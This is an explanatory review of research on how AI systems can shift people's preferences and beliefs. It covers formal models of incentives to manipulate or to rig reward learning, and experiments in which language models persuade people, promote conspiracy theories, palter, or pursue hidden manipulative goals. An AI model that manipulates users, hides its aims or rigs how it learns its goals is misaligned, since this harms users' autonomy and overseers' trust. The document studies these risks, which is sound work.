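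An AI scored by a person's initial preferences can't gain by changing the standard, but if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI arrives, it will keep him one and pull him back if he starts to have doubts. In the fruit example, the AI loses 5 points for every week the woman eats strawberries, so it has a reason to discourage her even if a friend has already taught her to enjoy them.

This rule can also push people away from their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man, also called Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that scores everything by this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he hates it once he starts. Scoring by natural shifts gives the same result, because he would have kept the ambition without the AI.

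Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, is meant to allow only influence that nobody could object to. A policy qualifies if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. The AI must choose a qualifying policy that no other qualifying policy beats under some reward functions without doing worse under others. By the woman's old taste, each week of strawberries loses 5 points, so the AI serves apples for ten weeks.

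ParetoUD recommends doing nothing in four of the five examples that Carroll and colleagues work through. In the fifth, Charlie drinks too little water, and the rule allows the AI to get him to drink more by making him anxious about dehydration. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess, which seems fair, since the extra water is good for him but many people would object to an AI that frightened him into drinking it.

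### The score ignores the method

Suppose the timing is the same in Case 1 (the tasting plan), Case 3 (the hidden strawberries) and Case 5 (the drug), so that she doesn't enjoy her fruit for three weeks and then likes strawberries for seven. Real-time scoring gives each case 70, initial scoring gives each 0 and final scoring gives each 100. None of these scores reflects whether she agreed to the method.

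The worse method can score higher if the timing differs. Suppose she eats apples for the first three weeks while a secret drug slowly takes effect. Real-time scoring gives the drug 85, against 70 for the tasting plan. A drug that worked immediately would score 100. An AI that maximised this score would choose drugging her over the tasting plan.

Carroll and colleagues also describe an example similar to Case 4, based on the cooking game Overcooked. They imagine a player who comes to enjoy whichever job she does. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a robot partner can score more if she enjoys carrying onions. It therefore blocks the plates until she gives up and carries onions. Withholding the other desserts in Case 4 works the same way.

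Another example shows that no scoring rule can solve this using the numbers alone. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad it did and wants it to nudge her whenever she is tired. Her case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob, but a rule based only on the model has to treat the two cases alike.

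Mathematically, a designer can add the missing information. Rewards can depend on the AI's actions as well as on the results, and Carroll and colleagues prove that a designer can turn any score for a whole history into an ordinary reward function, provided the model keeps a record of that history. The difficulty is finding out what people think of each method and putting it into numbers.

Suppose the designer learns that the woman hates the idea of hidden doses and subtracts 20 points for each of the three weeks in which the AI uses them. If she eats apples in those weeks, the score for Case 3 falls from 85 to 25, and the AI doesn't dose her porridge. Over a full year, however, hidden doses would score 445 after the penalty, against 260 for apples. A fixed penalty fails once the AI can earn points from the new taste for long enough, so prohibiting hidden doses would be safer.

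Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions assign value to changes from one reward function to another. The model could then directly represent the woman's preferences about how her own preferences change, though an AI might get more reward by changing those too.

### Learning that an AI cannot rig

If an AI's goal is to give a person whatever she likes, its goal changes when her tastes change. The AI may therefore have a reason to interfere with how it learns its goal. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates the problem with an agent that assigns equal probability to two possibilities: that it should bake cakes, and that it should cause deaths. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask a person which is right.

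The agent currently values one cake at 0.5 and three deaths at 1.5. If it asks, it expects to bake a cake half the time and cause three deaths the other half, which is worth 1 on average. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

The agent makes this mistake because it judges its future actions by its present values. If it judged them by the values it would have at the time, asking would be worth 2. But suppose it has already worked out that the answer will be "cake". Asking would then lead to one cake, worth 1, while not asking would still be worth 1.5, so it would choose not to ask.

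Armstrong's remedy is a condition he calls "conservation of expected ethics". Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to give each possible set of values later must equal the probability it gives that set now. An agent that knows it will hear "cake" must therefore value cake already. The condition must hold given any fact, or the agent could still avoid news that combines facts and values, such as "the right option is the harder one". Armstrong admits it isn't clear how to build such an agent.

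His other design adjusts the agent's score when its values change, subtracting the score it expects under the new values and adding the score it would have expected if the change had failed. The agent then gains nothing by causing or preventing the change.

Armstrong was writing about a machine's own values, but the adjustment also works in the fruit example if the AI's goal is to satisfy the woman's current taste. The tasting plan scores 35, because the first three weeks score 0 and the next seven count as if she were still eating apples. Apples score 50, so the AI has no reason to start the plan. The slow drug also scores 50 if she eats apples while it takes effect, so the AI has no reason either to give it or to withhold it.

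This design needs reliable estimates of what would have happened without the change. It also applies only to the kinds of change the programmer has specified. Armstrong wants the agent to resist illegitimate changes, so someone still has to distinguish them from legitimate ones. Both designs are theoretical, and he reports no experiments.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn a reward function while trying to score well by it. Such an agent may steer the learning towards an easier goal, refuse to learn, or choose actions that are worse by every reward function it considers possible. They call a learning process unriggable if the agent cannot steer it towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy, and uninfluenceable if it works by learning facts about the environment. They prove that every uninfluenceable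 process is unriggable, and that the converse holds if the set of possible environments is large enough.

Uninfluenceable learning suits cases where the AI is discovering a preference that already exists. The AI can find out whether the woman already enjoys ripe strawberries by offering her one. Whether she will like them in week ten, however, depends partly on what the AI does before then. The AI could instead learn a conditional fact, such as whether she would like them after three weeks of tasting. But it is equally a fact that she would like them after taking the drug, so the designer still has to decide which fact should guide the AI.

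### Path-specific objectives

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove the AI's reason to change people without deciding which preferences people should have. They call part of the world "delicate" if a good reward for it is hard to specify and deliberate action can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs are one example, and the woman's tastes could be another.

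Their method starts from the kind of causal diagram described earlier. In that diagram, the AI can have an incentive to control her taste only if a path leads from its action through her taste to its score. A path-specific objective leaves out this path by scoring each action as if her taste had developed as it would under some default action. It counts the action's other effects as usual.

In one test, an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river, takes the short path and scores 10. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so pushing gains it nothing. It takes the long way round and scores 1. But if the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short path.

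If the designer holds the woman's current taste fixed in the calculation, strawberries have an expected score of 0 and the AI serves apples. If a friend later teaches her to like strawberries, the AI's next calculation uses her new taste and it starts serving them. This is an advantage over scoring everything by her initial taste. But the AI has no reason to help her in Case 1, because a tasting plan raises the score only if her taste changes, and the calculation holds her taste fixed.

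The method also removes one kind of intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) says that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome helps it achieve its goal, which requires the same kind of path. The AI can still change her taste unintentionally. For example, it might put strawberries in every smoothie because they are cheap, and she might come to like them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore have to assume that the delicate part of the world is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They admit that this is hard to prove.

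The designer also has to choose the default action and estimate how the person's taste would have developed under it. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't identify these effects, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. The simulated users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. Three versions of the method slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. None stopped it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. An accurate recommender shows people more of what they already like, which in this simulation makes them like it more.

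This supports the narrow claim that the method removes an incentive with little loss of accuracy. It is poor evidence about real users, because the researchers wrote the rule for how preferences changed. It also shows that an AI can shift people's preferences a long way without any incentive to do so.

### Penalties for unnatural change

Carroll had earlier worked on a method that penalises preference change regardless of why the AI causes it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes predicting, before deployment, how a recommender will shift its users' preferences. Designers then define a baseline set of "safe shifts" and penalise the system in training for departing from them. The paper compares users' preferences with those they started with and those they would develop under random recommendations.

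In simulations, recommenders trained with the penalty stayed significantly closer to the safe shifts than those trained without it. The method's estimates also correlated strongly with the true results in the simulation and ranked the recommenders in the same order. These results are encouraging, but applying the method to real people rather than simulated users requires a model of how preferences lead to choices. Designers could check how well such a model predicts behaviour, but they have no direct record of what people prefer.

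In the fruit example, a penalty on the size of a change can perversely stop the tasting plan (Case 1) while allowing the slow drug (Case 5). Suppose the AI loses 3 points for each week in which she likes strawberries, because she would not have liked them otherwise. With real-time scoring, the tasting plan falls from 70 to 49, just below apples, but the slow drug falls from 85 to 64 and still scores highest. Raising the penalty above 5 points a week stops both.

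The choice of baseline also matters. Comparing her with how she would be without the AI counts against Case 1. A random menu may not be neutral, because it would sometimes include strawberries, and enough of them might change her taste by themselves.

### When the person is still learning what she likes

The models so far assume that the person's responses show what she currently likes, but she may not know yet. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) models an AI that helps someone who is still learning what she likes.

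In a bandit problem, a player chooses repeatedly among several slot machines and learns from the results which pays best. In the assistive version, the person doesn't know her own rewards at first but observes the reward after each pull. The robot sees only which machines she chooses. It has to infer her rewards from these choices while she is still learning them herself, and help her get a high total.

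Suppose the machines are varieties of strawberry. The woman tries a sour variety, dislikes it and avoids strawberries for a week. An AI that treats her choices as settled preferences would stop offering her strawberries. An AI that allows for her still learning what she likes might suggest another variety, especially if she has tried only one.

Chan and colleagues give conditions under which a robot can help successfully. They also find that someone who does better alone doesn't necessarily do better with the robot's help. A person can get more from a robot by making choices that reveal which rewards she has received. For example, a woman who regularly returns to varieties she enjoyed shows the AI more about what she likes than one who keeps trying new ones. Proof-of-concept experiments support the results. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021)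 adds a version in which the robot can observe how much each option's rewards vary, but leaves several tests for future work.

This model assumes the woman's rewards are fixed from the start, so it covers how she discovers her preferences but not how she acquires new tastes. If every tasting also makes her like strawberries a little more, the robot changes what it is trying to learn each time it suggests a berry.

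### Limits on influence

In the workshop paper *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that AI systems will influence preferences and ask how to limit that influence. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, because inaction always meets its conditions. Their alternative comes from control theory, which studies how to steer a changing system while keeping it within set limits.

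Their model tracks a person's beliefs separately from her preferences, and divides the preferences into layers, from momentary wants to lasting values. It also separates the AI's actions from the way designers have it present information and options. The AI tries to improve the person's well-being, as far as it can estimate it, subject to five constraints:

- Her layers of preference should not come into persistent conflict.
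- She should approve of the whole course of events when she looks back on it.
- Her preferences should not move too far or too fast from a baseline.
- Factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences should not grow.
- When the AI is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The third constraint limits how much the AI can influence the person's preferences. At each step, the designer measures the distance between the person's expected preferences under the AI and under a baseline policy. One cap applies to the distance at each step and another to the total. The baseline can include help, such as what a human tutor would do in education.

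In the fruit example, the baseline could be a friend who helps her with a tasting plan. Case 1 would then use none of the budget, but neither would Case 3 if the hidden doses changed her taste on the same schedule. Requiring her approval afterwards would not necessarily rule out Case 5, for the reasons discussed earlier.

The constraint on factual errors distinguishes the methods better. The hidden doses in Case 3 give her a false belief about her breakfast, but the constraint would apply to them only if a designer counted that as a belief that shapes her preferences. An AI meant to keep her options open would have a reason not to withhold desserts in Case 4, at least while it was unsure what she wanted.

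Kanwal and Tran present this as a sketch and report no experiments. They leave the distance measure, the baseline and the size of the budget open, and say these choices depend partly on values. Even if these were settled, the AI in Case 6 could probably meet all five constraints if the budget allowed Case 1. That AI leaves the woman with true beliefs, takes away none of her options and need not change her taste any faster than a tasting plan would.

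## Experiments on how AI systems change people's minds

The formal models assume that an AI can change a person, but don't specify how easily. Experimenters have measured this for language models, usually by paying people to exchange text messages with one for a few minutes and comparing their answers before and after. Language models are very good at changing opinions in the short term. Whether they would do worse with bad arguments is a separate question, and it matters more for telling persuasion from manipulation.

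### AI systems against expert humans

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

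The human experts included 56 debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers were professionals from a British fundraising firm, and half of them had held about 10,000 or more such conversations in their careers.

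| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for the coaching, where they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could look up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and no individual debater or layperson did better than the AI's average. Among people who had at first opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

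The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of these claims correlated closely with how far opinions moved.

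The AI changed people's minds by giving them information, as in ordinary persuasion. Whether it was closer to manipulation depends on why more claims work better, which Hackenburg and colleagues don't know. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener. Both explanations are compatible with people weighing reasons. People may also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, which is closer to manipulation because the length of a list is a poor guide to its quality.

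Long, fast messages may also leave people too little time to think of objections, which would count against the AI on Sunstein's test of sufficient reflection. Opinions formed with little thought tend to fade sooner, so the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on people's policy views, which are partly beliefs and partly preferences, had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI's effect did not fade faster than the human persuaders', but so little of either effect remained that this is only weak evidence that people had thought the arguments through.

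In the fourth experiment, people talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave returning participants another pound and could not detect a lasting effect of either.

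It is harder to say whether the AI obtained these donations by persuasion. Its instructions were to give facts about what a donation achieves, but people rated it higher than the canvassers on stirring their emotions and leading them from small commitments to larger ones. They also rated it higher on everything else, so these ratings may only reflect how convincing they found it overall.

The researchers did not tell people whether they were talking to a human or an AI. On the hidden-influence account of manipulation, this could be a reason to call the AI manipulative. Not telling people probably made little difference to the results, because earlier research found no sign that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive.

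### What makes an AI more persuasive

An earlier, larger experiment had found that an AI's persuasiveness came mainly from information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. They compared people whom an AI had tried to persuade with people who had no such conversation. The results were later published in *Science*.

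Larger models were more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Some other changes made more difference. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months apart and probably equal in size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial training stage. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, a larger gain than from telling it to use stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. Giving the AI information about the listener added less than half a point on average.

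One part of this experiment resembles the selected argument in Case 6. The researchers trained a second model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the AI drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for freely available models and made a small one as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. For the leading commercial models, it added only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

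On Klenk's account, this selection is manipulation because the second model scored replies only by how much they would change minds. A participant could hardly have noticed it. With the freely available models, selection added about one factual claim per conversation and slightly lowered the share of claims that were accurate. The AI in Case 6, by contrast, says only true things, and its predictions are always right.

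An automated check, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the claims in the experiment as more accurate than not. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o concentrated on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. The researchers estimated that an AI with the most persuasive combination of features would move opinions by 15.9 points and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

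This does not show that the false claims caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it persuaded people no better than when they told it to use information. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, the number of false claims had no detectable effect on persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The most likely explanation is that a model prompted to produce many facts gets more of them wrong, and that people respond to false claims much as they do to true ones.

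### Arguing for something false

Political opinions are hard to use as a test of reason-sensitivity (whether bad reasons would have failed to persuade) because a policy is neither true nor false, but researchers can check the claims people hear in support of it. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes in opinion. Participants who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were also about as likely as others to think their partner had lied or made things up.

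Conspiracy theories allow a more direct test, because most of them are false. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect was still present two months later. The AI was arguing for the truth, so the result couldn't show whether people would have resisted an AI arguing for something false. It can still be read as good news about human reasoning, since people gave up a false belief when an AI showed them evidence against it.

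Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with 3,996 Americans in four experiments, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them an AI that argued either for the theory or against it. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false. The table gives the average change in belief, in points.

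| AI system | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two rows, the AI was about as good at promoting a conspiracy theory as at debunking one. Participants also thought the arguments for the theories were better than the arguments against them. If reason-sensitivity means that people change their beliefs less when the AI argues for something false, the average change in belief was not reason-sensitive.

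But people did respond to evidence. Very large changes in belief were more likely when the AI argued against a theory. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI debunked the theory, compared with 7% when it promoted it. Corrections also worked. After each conversation that promoted a theory, the researchers told the participant that the AI had misled them and had a second AI rebut the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19 points and ended nearly 6 points below where it had started.

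People seem to respond to whatever looks like evidence without being able to tell, during the conversation, whether it is true. This is understandable, since they had chosen theories they were unsure about, and few of them could check a dozen claims about chemtrails or the September 11 attacks while reading. Someone who knew the subject would have been better able to judge the claims. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's advantage over humans was somewhat smaller with people who knew more about the issue. So whether an argument is reason-sensitive may depend on whether the listener can check it. The woman in the strawberry cases can judge a claim about flavour by eating a strawberry, but she would have to take the AI's word for a claim about vitamins.

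The third row of the table shows that an AI's honesty can partly make up for what listeners miss. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, its power to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, while its power to debunk them hardly changed. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the AI failed to argue for the theory, often because it set out the facts and ended up arguing against it. But even when it argued for the theory as instructed, its effect was only 64% as large as the standard version's.

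In this limited sense, truthful argument favours true conclusions. However, the AI produced the remaining 4.6 points with mostly accurate claims. Costello and colleagues suggest that it was paltering, or misleading people with true statements, as in the plane-crash example. It could emphasise suggestive facts, leave out context or put true claims side by side so that they seemed to support something false. The AI in Case 6 does not deceive the woman, but these results show that requiring it to make only true statements would not protect her if it tried to.

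The commercial models also differed in how often they promoted conspiracy theories when the researchers asked them to. Claude, Gemini and Grok usually did. GPT-5.2 complied in only about a fifth of conversations and more often argued against the theory, so people who talked to it believed the theory 14 points less on average. Claude, Gemini and Grok also made false claims at different rates. Such claims made up 41% of Claude's case for the theories and 89% of Gemini's, yet Claude changed people's beliefs at least as much. This comparison is weak evidence because the models differ in many other ways, but it gives no sign that an AI must lie more to persuade more.

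Beliefs also moved more easily than behaviour. In the last of the four experiments, people wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking cut the share of people willing to post in favour of the theory by about 24 percentage points. Promotion raised it by no more than 9 points with any model, and none of those increases was statistically significant. People may apply a higher standard to claims they repeat in public, where being wrong could damage their reputation. Nobody posted anything, though, and all the beliefs in these experiments were self-reported.

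It is unknown how long the false beliefs would have lasted. The researchers corrected them straight away, for good ethical reasons.

### Systems told to manipulate

The experiments on persuasion mostly asked the AI to argue a case, but other researchers have told an AI to manipulate people and measured the result. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 233 participants faced imaginary decisions about purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. One group discussed the decisions with a neutral assistant that tried to help them. A second group's assistant had a hidden aim of steering them to a harmful option, and a third group's assistant had the same aim and a set of psychological tactics to draw on.

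In the emotional problems, 42% of decisions moved to a harmful option after a conversation with either manipulative assistant, compared with 13% after one with the neutral assistant. For purchases, the rate was about 60% with the manipulative assistants, compared with either 28% (in the paper's results) or 36% (in its summary) with the neutral one. The psychological tactics made no clear difference to these rates. Most participants found the manipulative assistants helpful, and only a minority said they had noticed signs of a hidden motive.

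The trial shows that an AI with a hidden aim can lead people to make bad hypothetical choices. It doesn't show that manipulation works better than persuasion, because the neutral assistant gave different advice. A better comparison would include an assistant that argued for the same product but was open about its aim, for example by saying that it was working for the seller. If people followed its advice just as often, hiding the aim would still be wrong, but it would not explain the bad choices.

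Researchers at Google DeepMind came closer to this comparison. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with Gemini 3 Pro. For one group, the researchers gave the AI a hidden goal and told it to pursue it with manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. For another, they gave it the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead.

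In the policy conversations, the AI used at least one manipulative tactic in 30% of its replies when told to, and in 9% when not. Both versions changed more minds about policy than the cards did, with no significant difference between them. On investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening views people already leaned towards, but no better at reversing their views or getting them to invest a small bonus. On supplements, it reversed more preferences than the other version or the cards did. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, but this could be because the AI turned to these tactics with people who were already resisting.

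These results weaken the common assumption that manipulation is simply a stronger form of influence. They also mean that telling whether manipulation produced an effect requires examining what the AI said and what goal it had, because the size of the effect is not enough. Akbulut and colleagues therefore treat manipulative conduct as harmful whether or not it succeeds. However, both versions of their AI concealed a goal, so the experiment compares more and less manipulative behaviour but does not test a fully open persuader.

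The participants in this study also made small decisions that seemed real. They could sign a petition, give up part of a bonus for a trial of a supplement, or invest money. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, which the researchers explained afterwards. The results varied with the subject, and people in India responded differently from people in Britain and the United States in most comparisons. An AI that seems harmless on one subject in one country may therefore be harmful on another subject or in another country.

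### From beliefs and choices to tastes

All these experiments measured what people believed, supported or chose, and none measured a taste. For the strawberry cases, they are evidence about the first steps, in which the woman hears reasons and agrees to try the fruit. An AI that can get strangers to give an extra 21 pence to charity could probably get many people to taste a strawberry. But the woman would have to agree to several tastings, and the effect on donations was undetectable when the researchers next asked.

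In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had 480 people in Japan talk by text with an AI that encouraged them to eat regular or balanced meals. For some of them, a second AI joined the conversation, raised doubts at first and then agreed. People changed their attitudes more when they saw the second AI change its position, and most of all if they had chatted with it beforehand. A second AI that stayed unconvinced had the opposite effect. The study measured attitudes to healthy eating and did not require anyone to eat anything or say whether they enjoyed it.

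This is also a clear example of influence that is not reason-sensitive. The researchers had programmed the second AI to agree halfway through however poor the arguments were, so its agreement was no evidence that they were good. If the AI in Case 2 brought in another chatbot that pretended to start liking strawberries, the woman would still hear true reasons, but part of the influence on her would no longer depend on those reasons.

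Franklin and Ashton cite an experiment in which people changed their answers to match those of a group of robots. But agreeing with robots once is a much smaller change than acquiring a lasting preference.

Research on recommendations deals more directly with what people like. In experiments published in 2013, Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues showed people the rating that a recommender system had supposedly predicted they would give to a television programme or a joke. Their own ratings moved towards that number, even when the experimenters had invented or altered it. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, and it is not reason-sensitive, because an invented rating gives people no reason to like a joke.

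The number may change how much a person says she likes a programme without changing how much she likes it. For example, if she can't decide between three stars and four, she may use the number to choose. To find out whether it had changed her taste, the experimenters would have to ask her again much later, without showing the number, and preferably about similar programmes she had not yet rated.

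The blind tasting experiment described earlier could be extended to test an AI. The participants would all dislike strawberries at the start. One group would talk to an AI and then taste strawberries ten times, a second would only do the tastings, and a third would talk to the AI but taste nothing until the end. Private ratings months later would show whether the AI changed anyone's taste or only helped get them to try strawberries.

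### Everyday use and people's approval of the method

Most participants in these studies were volunteers from websites that pay people to answer surveys. They had agreed to talk with a stranger and had little reason to leave. In everyday life, many people would end the conversation much sooner. However, somebody who uses the same assistant every day may trust it far more than they would a stranger, and could hear its arguments many times. Costello and colleagues found that people who already trusted AI were easier to persuade in both directions, while frequent users were harder to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would make the effects last or build up.

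The main results also don't show whether people would approve of how the AI influenced them. Participants often rated the AI afterwards, but people can find an AI helpful without approving of its method. In Sabour and colleagues' trial, for example, participants gave even the manipulative assistants favourable ratings. Costello and colleagues' correction comes closer to a test of approval, because participants learned that the AI had misled them and then moved away from the view it had promoted. But the correction also rebutted the false claims, so participants may have been responding to the new evidence, to learning that the AI had deceived them, or to both. Researchers could separate the two by telling some participants only how the AI had chosen its arguments, without rebutting any of them. If those participants went back to their old views, it would suggest that they cared how the AI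 had persuaded them.

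## Deployed AI systems and the rules written for them

Outside persuasion experiments, people choose what to discuss with an AI and often ask it what to do. Records of these conversations show what people let an AI decide for them, but they can't establish cause and effect as a randomised trial can.

### What people ask Claude to decide

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers list Anthropic as their affiliation, so this is partly a company's study of its own product.

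To protect users' privacy, language models did the reading. Claude Haiku 4.5 first set aside conversations with little bearing on the subject, such as coding help, which left about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" on three risks:

- Reality distortion potential: the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs.
- Value judgment distortion potential: the user hands moral judgments to the AI, so its values could replace her own.
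- Action distortion potential: the user hands over decisions or actions that ought to express her values, for example by sending a break-up message that the AI wrote.

The study measures the potential for distortion because a transcript rarely shows what someone valued beforehand. Sharma and colleagues compare the AI to a doctor who controls a patient's prescriptions and shapes what she believes about her health. The doctor could misuse this position, but whether the patient is worse off depends on how the doctor uses it. The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

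| Kind of distortion | Mild potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 conversations | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgment | 1 in 70 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | 1 in 50 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The figures for potential are approximate and come from Anthropic's own summary of the study. Severe cases are rare, but at this rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. The risk also depends heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

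In the serious value judgment cases, users asked, for example, whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. The AI gave definite verdicts, called the partner toxic or narcissistic, and sometimes told the user to leave. Users rarely argued. Anthropic concludes that these users are not passive victims of manipulation, because they ask for the verdicts and voluntarily let the AI judge for them.

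That is a fair description of the transcripts, but it doesn't show whether the influence is legitimate. The woman in Case 1 asks for a particular change in herself, whereas someone who asks whether he was wrong to shout at his brother wants an answer, and may not realise that a hundred such answers could change how he judges people.

Sharma and colleagues define values as deep principles that guide a person across many situations, and their instructions to the classifier list minor lifestyle decisions as low-stakes. A conversation about a taste for strawberries would therefore hardly register in their study, which is evidence about much more important changes.

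### What a transcript leaves out

The classifier's accuracy is reasonable but not high. One person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, and Claude Opus 4.5 matched these ratings exactly 74% of the time. It came within one level 96% of the time, but one level on a four-level scale can separate mild from moderate. In a separate check, the first screening step discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full classifier would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

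Even a perfect classifier would analyze only one conversation at a time. That conversation wouldn't show whether the user sent the message after closing the window, or whether her views had been drifting for months. It also wouldn't show what she would have been like without the AI. Sharma and colleagues therefore treat their counts of actual distortion as a probable lower bound and don't take the empty cell in the table as evidence that no one's values changed.

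Of the strawberry cases, Case 4 would be easier to recognize from a transcript than Case 3, because its transcript would include the nagging, while Case 3's might contain only small talk about breakfast.

### Ratings and regret

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues ran their classifiers on more than 500,000 rated conversations and found that those with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions got a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. The share was below average when there were signs that a user's actions or value judgments had actually been distorted, but above average when a user seemed to have adopted a false belief.

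The low ratings are less informative than they look because the classifier uses regret as one sign that a distortion happened, so it selects for unhappy users. The low rating for value judgments is especially doubtful because the researchers could not find any genuine examples of that kind on which to check the classifier.

Expressions of regret are still useful evidence. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent messages drafted or coached by the AI to partners, former partners or relatives. Many regretted it at once, and said that the message "wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. But most people who had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies kept believing in them. Regret is therefore most likely to be missing where the AI has changed someone's beliefs most thoroughly, which makes it unreliable in the same way as later approval.

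The share of rated conversations with at least moderate potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Possible causes include changes in the AI, in the people who use it, in what they are willing to tell it, and in which conversations they rate.

### Training on users' approval

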